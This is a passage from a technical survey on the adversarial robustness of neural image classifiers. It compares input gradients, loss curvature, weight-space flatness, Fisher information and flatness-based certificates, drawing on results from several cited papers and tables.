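The reason is that the cross-entropy loss curves even when the scores are linear. Differentiating the formula for the loss gradient once more gives

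H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σ over classes k of (p_k − y_k)∇²F_k

Here J contains the score gradients, p the probabilities, y the correct label and ∇²F_k the second derivatives of each score. The first part depends on how steep the scores are, and only the second depends on how much they curve.

With two classes, the largest eigenvalue of the first part is p(1 − p) times the squared norm of the margin gradient. If p is 0.9 and the margin gradient has norm 10, the eigenvalue is 9. Halving the norm with p fixed reduces it to 2.25. Penalizing loss curvature therefore partly penalizes score gradients.

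*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) goes further and argues that the second part is negligible. It makes this argument for squared error and suggests that cross-entropy should behave similarly. If the second part is negligible, loss curvature would mostly be another measure of the score gradients, so it would make little sense to ask which matters more. The decomposition may also explain why the gradient lined up so well with the direction of greatest curvature after adversarial training. In a two-class network with linear scores, the two directions are identical.

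### Lower curvature without smaller gradients

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, came closest to separating curvature from gradient size. They used a measure they call normalised curvature, which is the norm of the loss Hessian divided by the norm of the loss gradient. Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so training can't lower it simply by scaling the gradients down.

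They derived an upper bound on normalised curvature from the curvatures and slopes of the individual layers, and used it to design a network with three changes:

1. The activation is a smooth version of ReLU with an adjustable bend. At one extreme it is a ReLU and at the other it is a straight line. Training penalises sharp bends.
2. Each convolutional and fully connected layer has spectral norm 1.
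3. Batch normalisation can stretch the signal only up to a learned limit, which training also penalises.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and measured the loss gradient and Hessian at test images. The attacked columns show percentage accuracy under a gradient attack at two ℓ2 radii.

| Training method | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | No attack | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
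| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4 | 37.6 | 16.1 |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.2 | 39.7 | 17.7 |
| Smooth activation and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4 | 38.0 | 16.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 38.1 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 39.0 |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3 | 63.4 | 42.7 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 45.0 |

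The low-curvature network's Hessian norm was about a fifth of the ordinary network's, but its gradients were no smaller and its robust accuracy was only about two points higher. The network with a smooth activation and weight decay gained even less. All four networks with gradient norms below 10, including the one trained with CURE, were far more robust. The CURE network's gradients were as small as those of the network trained with the gradient penalty, but its normalised curvature was higher, which suggests that CURE worked mainly by shrinking the gradients.

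Based on the quadratic bound, we would have expected low curvature to help more than it did. At a radius of 0.1, using the ordinary network's average gradient and curvature, the bound allows the loss to rise by about 32, with 2 from the gradient and 30 from the curvature. For the low-curvature network, it allows a rise of about 8. These totals are upper limits, which an attacker reaches only if the gradient lines up with the direction of greatest curvature and the curvature stays high along the whole path. A few images with extreme curvature may also dominate the averages.

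Lower curvature helped more once the gradients were small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised robust accuracy by 0.8 percentage points at a radius r of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2. The gain grew with the radius, which fits the theory, where the gradient term grows with r and the curvature term with r². The ranking was similar under a stronger attack. Robust accuracy was 22.1% for ordinary training, 23.7% for the low-curvature design, 50.3% for the gradient penalty, 52.5% for the combination and 55.2% for adversarial training.

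These radii are small, and the results come mainly from one architecture, though Srinivas and colleagues found similar changes in gradients and curvature on SVHN and with a VGG-11 network. Their claim that low curvature is necessary for robustness doesn't follow from their theorem, because it gives only an upper bound on how much the output can change. Such a bound can show that low curvature helps guarantee robustness, but not that robustness requires it. For example, the margin 2 + sin(1000x) has a curvature of up to a million, but the prediction never changes because the margin is always positive.

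Normalised curvature rose from 271 to 359 when only the convolutional layers were constrained. Srinivas and colleagues think batch normalisation compensated for the constraint, as Liang and Huang suspected in their own experiments. Limiting only batch normalisation lowered the curvature to 66, and changing only the activation lowered it to 57.

Gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, but their ratio, the normalised curvature, hardly changed. A likely reason is that higher confidence shrinks both norms by a similar factor. In the logistic classifier, the loss gradient is w(1 − p) and the second derivative is w²p(1 − p), so both vanish as p approaches 1, while their ratio, wp, stays close to w.

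Lower-curvature activations may also help during adversarial training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that they largely prevent the drop in robust test accuracy that often occurs late in training. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also studies activations, but it measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights rather than the inputs.

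### The collapse of single-step adversarial training

Curvature has a clearer role when training uses a single-step attack. The fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is linear within the attack radius. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked how this linearity breaks down by measuring gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the radius. Alignment is 1 when the gradient keeps its direction and near 0 when the two gradients are almost perpendicular.

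They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Around epoch 23, three things happened together:

- Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.
- Accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.
- Accuracy under the single-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

The network had become good at resisting the perturbations that the single step produced, but those were no longer the worst ones.

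Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that starting the single step from a random point helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Earlier work had suggested the random start as a way to give training a wider variety of perturbations. Shortening the ordinary step from 8/255 to 7/255 gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Neither change removes the cause of the collapse, which still occurred at a radius of 10/255 with a random start.

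They reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so a tiny random change to the image switched many ReLUs on or off, which changed the direction of the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no such filter in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds the penalty

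1 − cos(∇loss(x), ∇loss(x + η))

where η is random noise within the attack radius. Multiplying the gradients by any positive number leaves the penalty unchanged, so unlike CURE it can't work by shrinking them. On CIFAR-10 it prevented the collapse at radii of up to 32/255, although training took about three times as long as with the plain single step.

This is good evidence that losing local linearity causes the collapse. It doesn't show that linearity alone makes a network robust, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined the penalty with adversarial training. Keeping the loss locally linear makes the single-step attack accurate, and training against an accurate attack can make the gradient smaller.

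Other methods support the same explanation. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) proposes penalising the error of the linear approximation along the single step. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) prevents the collapse by adding noise to the images, and attributes this to better local linearity rather than to more varied training images.

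The collapse doesn't always happen, and when it does depends on the setup. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw none on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255, whereas Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw their Swin-B collapse at 4/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also trained a robust CIFAR-10 network with two-step attacks at 8/255, although Qin and colleagues had ended up with zero robust accuracy using two steps.

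### Networks with low curvature that are still fragile

A classifier with linear scores has no score curvature, but it can still be easy to fool. The earlier example had 3,072 input values, each with a weight of 0.01, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can move the score by 0.96. If the margin is 0.5, changing each value by little more than 4/255 is enough to change the prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues had this case in mind when they attributed adversarial examples to linearity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that linearity is associated with robustness. The two findings are compatible because a linear loss is hard to attack when it is nearly flat, but a single gradient step is enough when it is steep.

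Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that convolutional networks with random weights fall into the steep case. They consider two-class networks in which the sign of a single output gives the class. For any fixed input whose entries are at most 1 in size, one gradient step changes the predicted class with at least 95% probability. The length of that step doesn't grow with the number of input entries, N. An input with entries of size about 1 has length about √N, so the length of the step relative to the input shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

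A simplified version of their proof follows the gradient continuously instead of taking one step. With high probability, for some constants a and C:

1. The output at the input is at most a in size.
2. The gradient there has norm at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient norm therefore stays above 2C/3 throughout that ball. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The low curvature described in the third step helps the attacker here because it keeps the gradient large along the path.

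The theorem covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers, smooth activations and restrictions on how the width changes between layers. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU. Training can change both the slope and the curvature, so we can infer little from the theorem about how fragile any particular trained network is. But it shows that low curvature isn't sufficient for robustness, even in networks with many layers.

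### The curvature of a path through feature space

Some research on robustness uses "curvature" differently, to mean how sharply the path traced by a network's internal features turns as a video plays. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) fed videos to neural networks one frame at a time and measured the average angle by which this path turns from one frame to the next.

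The adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts. Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened the path more were more accurate under one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Networks designed to resist ordinary image corruptions didn't straighten the videos' paths in this way.

A network with zero input curvature can still change how sharply a path turns. Suppose three frames are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the path through them turns by 90 degrees. A layer that adds the two coordinates gives 0, 1 and 2, which is a straight path. A layer that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gives 0, 1 and 0, so the path turns by 180 degrees. Both layers are linear, so their input curvature is zero. Straighter paths in robust networks are therefore not evidence that those networks have small second derivatives.

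## Do the weights say more about robustness than the input gradients?

A network's weights determine its output for every input, so in principle they contain everything about its robustness. To use them in practice, people need a summary of the weights that predicts robustness better than the size of the input gradients does. The usual choice is weight-space flatness, which measures how little the loss rises when the weights change. Flatness is related to the input gradients because the first layer multiplies its weights by the input.

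### How the first layer links weights and inputs

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derived the link for a network with a single output f whose first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁. Write b for the derivative of f with respect to the product W₁x. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂W₁ = b xᵀ and ∂f/∂x = W₁ᵀ b

The norm of the first gradient is ‖b‖ · ‖x‖. The norm of the second is at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖b‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm. Eliminating ‖b‖ gives

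‖∂f/∂x‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∂f/∂W₁‖

So if the output responds little to the first-layer weights, it also responds little to the input, unless W₁ is very large or x is very small.

The same idea works without derivatives. For any input perturbation δ, there is a change E in the first-layer weights that has exactly the same effect on this input:

W₁(x + δ) = (W₁ + E)x, with E = W₁δxᵀ / ‖x‖²

The weight change E has size at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖. Suppose an image has ℓ2 length 28 and W₁ has norm 2. An input perturbation of length 0.5 then has the same effect as a weight change of size at most 0.036. If no weight change that small alters the prediction for this image, no input perturbation of length 0.5 does either.

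Ma and Ying connect the inequality with flatness by considering a network that fits every training example exactly under a squared-error loss. For such a network, the eigenvalues of the loss's second-derivative matrix with respect to all the weights, W, add up to the average of ‖∂f/∂W‖² over the training examples. A small sum means the minimum is flat, and by the inequality it also limits the average squared input gradient at the training points.

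Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, extended the inequality to all layers. For one output,

‖∂f/∂x‖² ≤ ‖∂f/∂W‖² / (T₁² + T₂² + …)

where W now includes the biases, and layer i contributes

Tᵢ = √(1 + ‖hᵢ‖²) / (‖Wᵢ‖ · ‖hᵢ′‖)

Here hᵢ is the signal entering layer i, and ‖hᵢ′‖ is the largest factor by which the earlier layers stretch a small change in the network's input. If a two-layer network has T₁ = 3 and T₂ = 4, its input gradient is at most a fifth of its weight gradient. Deeper layers add little to the sum when the earlier layers greatly stretch small changes in the input. This can happen in Soleymani and colleagues' batch-normalised networks even when every weight matrix has norm 1.

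Both proofs treat every entry of a weight matrix as a separate weight. A convolution reuses the same few weights at every position, so the inequality can fail. For example, if a single weight w multiplies two pixels and the output is wx₁ − wx₂, changing w has no effect when both pixels equal 1. The weight gradient is then zero, but the input gradient is (w, −w). Ma and Ying count convolutional networks among those their analysis covers, but for such networks the evidence for the link between flatness and input gradients is experimental.

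### Why the link runs only one way

A robust network can be very sensitive to its weights. Suppose the margin of a two-class network with one input is

1 + 100 · (w₁x − w₂x)

and both weights equal 1. The two terms cancel, so the margin is 1 everywhere, the input gradient is zero, and no perturbation can change the prediction. Yet at x = 1, lowering w₁ by 0.02 turns the margin into −1. In the notation above, b is large but W₁ᵀb is zero. Flatness is therefore not necessary for robustness.

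Flatness can also change while the function stays the same. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can multiply the weights entering a unit by 10 and divide those leaving it by 10 without changing the function. Take f = a · ReLU(wx) with a = w = x = 1. The squared weight gradient is (ax)² + (wx)² = 2. After rescaling to w = 10 and a = 0.1, it is about 100, although f and its input gradient are unchanged. The flatness of the whole network, taken alone, is therefore partly arbitrary. The first-layer inequality still holds, because its right-hand side multiplies ‖W₁‖, which has grown tenfold, by ‖∂f/∂W₁‖, which has shrunk tenfold.

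Ma and Ying reply that training rarely produces such lopsided networks, because gradient descent nearly preserves the balance between the norms of neighbouring layers. In a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the norm of W₁ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in the first 20,000 steps and was 2.27 after 50,000. So although rescaling shows that flatness isn't a property of the function, flatness could still be informative about the networks that training produces.

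High confidence is harder to dismiss, because ordinary training does produce it. In the earlier logistic classifier, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−wx)), the second derivative of the loss with respect to the weight is x²p(1 − p). At x = 2, this is 0.42 for w = 1 and 0.000000008 for w = 10. The second classifier is about 50 million times flatter by this measure, but its decision boundary is in the same place. Ma and Ying's squared-error analysis avoids this problem, but most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, where high confidence shrinks both the loss's curvature in the weights and its input gradient.

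### Do flatter networks have smaller input gradients?

Ma and Ying compared the weight gradients and input gradients of many trained networks, with a fully connected architecture on Fashion-MNIST and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. The two kinds of gradient were strongly correlated, and both tended to be small when the learning rate was high and the batches were small.

Ma and Ying's explanation is that gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η in any direction, because each step would overshoot by more than the last. But the resulting limit on the gradients is very weak. It allows an average squared weight gradient of up to 2/η times the number of weights, which is 20 million for a network with a million weights and a learning rate of 0.1. They also derive a bound on how much a perturbation can change the output, but it applies only near the training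 points and only if the weight gradients there don't grow too quickly as the weights change.

Dherin and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The average squared norm of the score gradients at the training images fell when they penalised the weight gradient of the loss, raised the learning rate or used smaller batches. Higher learning rates and smaller batches also improved accuracy on unperturbed test images. These experiments support a link between flatness and small gradients at the training points, but the researchers didn't test attacks or divide the gradients by the margins.

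Sharpness-aware minimisation trains for flatness directly. Each update moves the weights a short distance in a direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. By the first-layer argument, this should also discourage steep input gradients, but the effect may be weak for individual images. All the images in a batch share one weight change, chosen to raise their average loss, whereas an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each image. Suppose a batch has 128 images whose weight gradients all have length g and are perpendicular to one another. If the network fits these images exactly under a squared-error loss, the average loss has a maximum curvature of only g²/128, although each image's own loss has a maximum curvature of g².

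*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* compares sharpness-aware minimisation with other ways to stabilise attribution maps, which show how much each pixel influenced a prediction. It proposes using a large learning rate to reach flatness with less computation, and argues that this lowers input curvature too. The proof assumes that a sum much like Dherin and colleagues' T₁² + T₂² + … doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. In convolutional networks, the large learning rate made gradient-based maps more stable with little extra computation, whereas sharpness-aware minimisation needs a second backward pass for every update. But stable maps don't imply robust predictions. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so its gradient map never changes, however easy the classifier is to fool.

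### Flatness of the robust loss

The results so far concern the ordinary loss. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, studied the robust loss, which is the largest loss an attacker can cause within the allowed radius. They asked how much this loss rises when the weights change:

(robust loss with weights w + ν) − (robust loss with weights w)

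The attacker starts over after each weight change ν. The change in each layer is limited to a fraction of that layer's norm so that rescaling doesn't affect the result. One measure averages the rise over ten random changes, with a limit of 50%. The other uses the rise from the worst change found by a search, with a limit of 0.075%.

Stutz and colleagues wanted to explain robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images falls late in adversarial training while robustness on the training images keeps improving. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, using adversarial training and many variants of it, and attacked them with AutoAttack on 1,000 test images. The table shows some of their results, with accuracies in per cent. Smaller rises mean flatter networks. Early stopping saves the network when its robustness on held-out images is highest,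 but the two rises were measured at the end of training.

| Training method | Robust accuracy at the end | Robust accuracy with early stopping | Average rise | Worst rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment | 46.0 | 46.5 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 45.7 | 46.4 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| TRADES | 43.3 | 46.6 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4 | 43.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
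| Weight averaging | 40.0 | 47.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Adversarial training | 37.2 | 45.4 | 1.21 | 6.48 |

AutoAugment distorts the training images in automatically chosen ways, and Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss. Adversarial weight perturbation, a 2020 method, combines adversarial training with the idea behind sharpness-aware minimisation. It perturbs the weights to raise the robust loss and trains the network to keep that loss low despite the perturbation.

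Across all their networks, robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with the average rise but only 0.54 with the worst rise. This is surprising if worst-case weight changes matter most, as the work on adversarial weight perturbation had suggested. Stutz and colleagues caution that the worst-case measure depends heavily on the chosen limit, which makes it harder to compare methods.

The correlation of 0.85 is with robust loss, which can fall without any change in robust accuracy. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probabilities has a loss of about 2.3, but the overfitted networks had robust losses of around 4 because they were confidently wrong on attacked images. Making such a network less confident lowers its robust loss and probably flattens it too. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, reduced the average rise from 1.21 to 0.65 but raised robust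 accuracy by only 1.6 points.

Much of the benefit also comes from avoiding the late decline in robustness. At the end of training, adversarial weight perturbation leads ordinary adversarial training by 8.5 points. With early stopping it leads by 1.0, a difference that could be chance with 1,000 test images. Entropy-SGD ended with the smallest average rise of any method but was less robust than ordinary adversarial training when both used early stopping. Stutz and colleagues found that early stopping selects flatter networks, so flatness seems to be a good indicator of robust overfitting. It is less clear whether flatness also indicates how robust a network will be if training stops at the right time.

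The definition of robust-loss flatness also already includes an attack on the input, so flatness is not an alternative to input sensitivity. By the formula for E above, some weight changes have exactly the same effect on a given image as a further input perturbation. The worst-case measure therefore partly reflects how the network would perform under a larger attack.

Stutz and colleagues say that the flatness of the ordinary loss can't be expected to track robustness. They also found no correlation between robustness and the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix in weight space, a common measure of sharpness. Scaling their baseline's weights up lowered this eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, but neither change affected robustness.

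### Flatter but less robust

Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, found cases where the flatter network was less robust. They compared centralised adversarial training, in which several computers all update one model, with decentralised training, in which each computer has its own model and regularly averages its weights with those of its neighbours.

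Their theory predicts that, with large batches and a small attack radius, decentralised training escapes sharp minima faster than centralised training and so favours flatter ones. Loss plots for networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet were consistent with this. At larger attack radii, the decentralised networks were sometimes sharper, but with large batches they still had higher accuracy under AutoAttack.

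Cao and colleagues conclude that flatness isn't the only thing that determines robustness. Under strong attacks, centralised training with large batches also did worse at minimising the training loss, which may explain its lower robustness, since a flat minimum is of little use if the loss there is high. But Cao and colleagues judged flatness by eye, which Stutz and colleagues had found unreliable.

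In large language models, average and worst-case flatness can be very different. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of several models in random directions and found that benchmark scores stayed the same up to a certain distance, then collapsed. For one model with seven billion weights, they found with 99% confidence that moving a given distance left its safety score intact in more than 90% of random directions. But in the worst direction, even a short move destroyed the abilities they tested.

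Chen and colleagues argue that this sharpness also makes the models vulnerable to altered inputs. A model's first layer turns each token into a vector. If this layer can produce every possible vector, then for any change to its weights, some change to its input has the same effect. This reverses the first-layer argument, but it doesn't limit how large the input change must be. The change may also not correspond to any text an attacker could type.

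### A certificate based on the last layer

Some researchers measure flatness only in the last layer, which is much cheaper. Let h be the features entering that layer, and let its weight matrix W have one row per class. For two classes with rows w₁ and w₂, where p is the probability of one of them, a measure called relative flatness equals

‖h‖² · p(1 − p) · ‖w₁ − w₂‖²

Smaller values mean a flatter loss. The true label doesn't appear in this formula, so the loss is as flat at a confident wrong prediction as at a confident right one. If an attack moves an image from 99.9% confidence in the right class to 99.9% confidence in the wrong one, the factor p(1 − p) rises from 0.001 to 0.25 at the decision boundary and then falls back to 0.001. The loss can therefore be as flat around an adversarial example as around the original image. Flatness at an image describes only its immediate surroundings,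 and the attack may move the image beyond them.

To get a guarantee for a whole neighbourhood, Walter and colleagues converted a simpler upper bound on this measure into a certificate. The bound is

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − Σ pₖ²)

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and the pₖ are the class probabilities. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, identified two separate problems with using this bound.

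First, the bound depends on how we write the classifier. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. Suppose there is one feature, h = 1, with weights of 0 and log 2. The probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, and the bound is about 0.21. If we add 100 to both weights, the probabilities don't change but the bound rises to about 8,950, and adding more can make it as large as we like. Even setting one class's row to zero, a standard convention, doubles the bound on average compared with making the rows average to zero.

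Subtracting the average row from every row fixes this and gives the smallest bound for that classifier. A certificate that depends on the representation could still be valid, but its radius would sometimes be smaller than necessary. Using such a bound as a training penalty is a bigger problem, because networks that make identical predictions then receive different updates. Opazo confirmed this in 45 paired tests.

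The second problem makes the certificate invalid. Its derivation assumes that the loss gradient is zero for each training example at a minimum, when only the average gradient has to be. Opazo's counterexample uses the same classifier, where the input itself is the feature:

1. The training set has three copies of x = 1. Two have the label "1" and one has the label "0".
2. The average loss is lowest when the probability of class 1 is 2/3, which the weights 0 and log 2 achieve.
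3. At that point the two examples of class 1 pull the weights one way and the example of class 0 pulls them equally hard the other way. The average gradient is zero, but none of the individual gradients is.
4. Moving a class 1 input from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232. The certificate's formula allows a rise of only 0.000011, more than 210 times less.

In this example, the guaranteed limit on the loss fails, but the prediction doesn't change because class 1 remains more likely. For a permitted rise of 0.0001 in the loss, the formula gives a certified radius of 0.0299, yet moving the input by 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the permitted amount.

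Opazo's repaired bound says that a change d in the features raises the loss by at most

‖d‖ · ‖g‖ + (D² / 8) · ‖d‖²

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between any two rows of W. In the counterexample, this is within 0.1% of the true rise. The bound has the same form as the gradient-and-curvature bound in the previous section. To turn it into a radius for images, we also need a Lipschitz constant for the layers that compute the features. So repairing this weight-based certificate brings back both a gradient and a Lipschitz bound.

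Opazo also tested the missing gradient term on five CIFAR-10 networks and 2,048 test images by perturbing the features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For perturbations of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the original formula's main curvature term in every case. The repaired bound held in every test but loosened as the perturbations grew. At 1% of the features' length, it was typically 38 times the actual rise in loss.

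### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much a probability distribution changes when some quantity changes slightly. In a classifier, that quantity can be the input or the weights, and each choice gives a different matrix.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose the largest eigenvalue of the input-space matrix as a measure of robustness. The matrix is

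F(x) = Σ over classes k of pₖ · (∇ₓ log pₖ)(∇ₓ log pₖ)ᵀ

and a small perturbation δ changes the predicted distribution by about ½ δᵀFδ, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. F also equals Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, the first part of the loss curvature formula from the previous section. It contains the score gradients J and the probabilities but no information about the weights beyond that, so it isn't an alternative to measuring gradients.

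Zhang and colleagues see the weighting by confidence as an advantage because they consider confident predictions stable. But the eigenvalue, like the loss gradient, can shrink while the decision boundary stays in place. For the logistic classifier at x = 2, raising w from 1 to 10 reduces the eigenvalue from 0.105 to 0.0000002.

They also state that the eigenvalue is at most the largest pₖ(1 − pₖ) times the squared spectral norm of J. This bound is too small by a factor of 2. If two classes have scores x and −x, then at x = 0 the eigenvalue is 1, but the stated bound is 0.5.

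In the CIFAR-10 comparison, the new measure, a local Lipschitz estimate and a CLEVER-based estimate all ranked four networks in the same order. The attack columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for small successful perturbations.

| Network | Lipschitz estimate | Fisher eigenvalue | Carlini–Wagner attack | 20-step gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
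| DenseNet-121 | 0.47 | 2.18 | 54.55 | 94.81 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 22.97 | 89.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 39.39 | 96.97 |
| VGG-16 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 14.29 | 55.95 |

ViT-B/16, a transformer, scores as more robust than ResNet-18 on both gradient-based measures, but both attacks succeeded more often against ViT-B/16. Averaging the reciprocal of the eigenvalue instead puts the four networks in the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack, though with so few networks that could easily be luck. Zhang and colleagues also derived a theoretical ranking from products of layer norms. VGG-16 came second to last in that ranking but resisted both attacks best.

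The weight-space matrix replaces ∇ₓ with the gradient with respect to the weights. It is a separate object, so the results above are not evidence about it. For a fully connected first layer, applying Ma and Ying's inequality to each log-probability shows that

sum of the eigenvalues of F(x) ≤ (‖W₁‖² / ‖x‖²) · (same sum for the first-layer weights)

A small weight-space matrix therefore implies a small input-space matrix when W₁ isn't too large. The weight-space matrix also shrinks as the network becomes more confident, so its size can be misleading in the same way.

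### Finding adversarial directions from the weights

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, use the weights to find the directions in which an input is vulnerable. Their method is for ReLU networks and needs no backpropagation to the input:

1. Run the network forwards, and at each hidden layer record the vector z that enters the ReLU.
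2. Keep the negative entries of z, set the others to zero, and divide by the length of the result to get a vector v. The ReLU's output is then z − v(v·z). For z = (2, −3, −4), v is (0, −0.6, −0.8) and the output is (2, 0, 0).
3. Multiply v by the transposed weight matrices of that layer and all earlier ones. This gives a direction in input space.

A network with L layers has L − 1 such directions for each input. During training, Johnson and Rim penalise the network's response along these directions, so they don't have to search for adversarial examples. The method is named after the Householder reflection, which flips a vector across a plane and is closely related to the formula in step 2.

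In tests on MNIST, they removed the components of adversarial perturbations that lay along these directions, and the attack success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.42%. Much of the perturbations' effect therefore comes from their components along the identified directions.

Each epoch of training adds about as much computation as 2.8 attack steps, so training takes 8.7 times less computation than 40-step adversarial training. The resulting networks were as robust as those from 40-step training for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 length, and as robust as those from three-step training up to 2%. Beyond that, adversarial training did better. A typical MNIST digit has an ℓ2 length of about 9, so these limits correspond to perturbations of roughly 0.11 and 0.18. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, fooling the undefended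 MNIST networks required an average perturbation of 1.57.

Johnson and Rim conclude that training for robustness doesn't require differentiating with respect to the input, and their results support this for small perturbations on MNIST. This doesn't imply that the weights contain information the gradients lack. In a ReLU network, the weights and the list of active units determine the score gradients exactly, since multiplying the weight matrices together with the inactive units set to zero gives J. Step 3 also resembles backpropagation, which multiplies by transposed weight matrices too. For the first hidden layer, its result is the gradient of the length of the negative part of z with respect to the input.

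## Can a network become more robust while its input gradients stay large?

Nearly all the robust networks in earlier sections had small input gradients, whether training penalised those gradients, penalised curvature or used attacked images. Robustness may require small gradients, or the usual training methods may happen to produce both. To find out which, we need a network that becomes more robust while its gradients stay large.

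### Steep scores that never change the prediction

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues call a small gradient norm a "necessary condition" for robustness. As the earlier margin 2 + sin(1000x) showed, logic doesn't require it. To see how steep scores can be harmless, take a two-class network with one input x and the margin

1 + 0.5 · sin(100x)

The margin never drops below 0.5, so the prediction never changes. At x = 0 the margin is 1 and its slope is steepest, at 50. If the margin kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero after a distance of 0.02, but it starts rising again after about 0.016. The loss gradient at x = 0 is also large, about 13.4, but the cross-entropy loss never exceeds 0.47, which is below the 0.69 at which misclassification starts.

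The margin can be this steep only because it also curves sharply. Suppose an attacker with radius ε can raise the loss by at most Δ, and the curvature within that radius is at most ν. Let g be the gradient norm at the image. A step of length ε in the steepest direction raises the loss by at least gε − νε²/2. This rise can't exceed Δ, so

g ≤ Δ/ε + νε/2

The same argument works for any shorter step r. When the curvature is high, the best choice is r = √(2Δ/ν), which gives

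g ≤ √(2Δν)

The table shows the largest possible gradient for Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5.

| Curvature ν | Largest gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 70.7 |

The last row fits the sine example if we read Δ as the most the margin can fall from its value at x = 0. The sine's curvature reaches 5,000, and its slope of 50 is within the limit. A robust network with low curvature must therefore have small gradients, but one with high curvature can have large gradients if its loss soon levels off or turns back after rising steeply, in every direction an attacker might take.

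The robust Swin-B networks show no sign of such high curvature. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the norm of the loss's second-derivative matrix at validation images. It averaged about a million with ordinary training, 0.79 with the gradient penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training.

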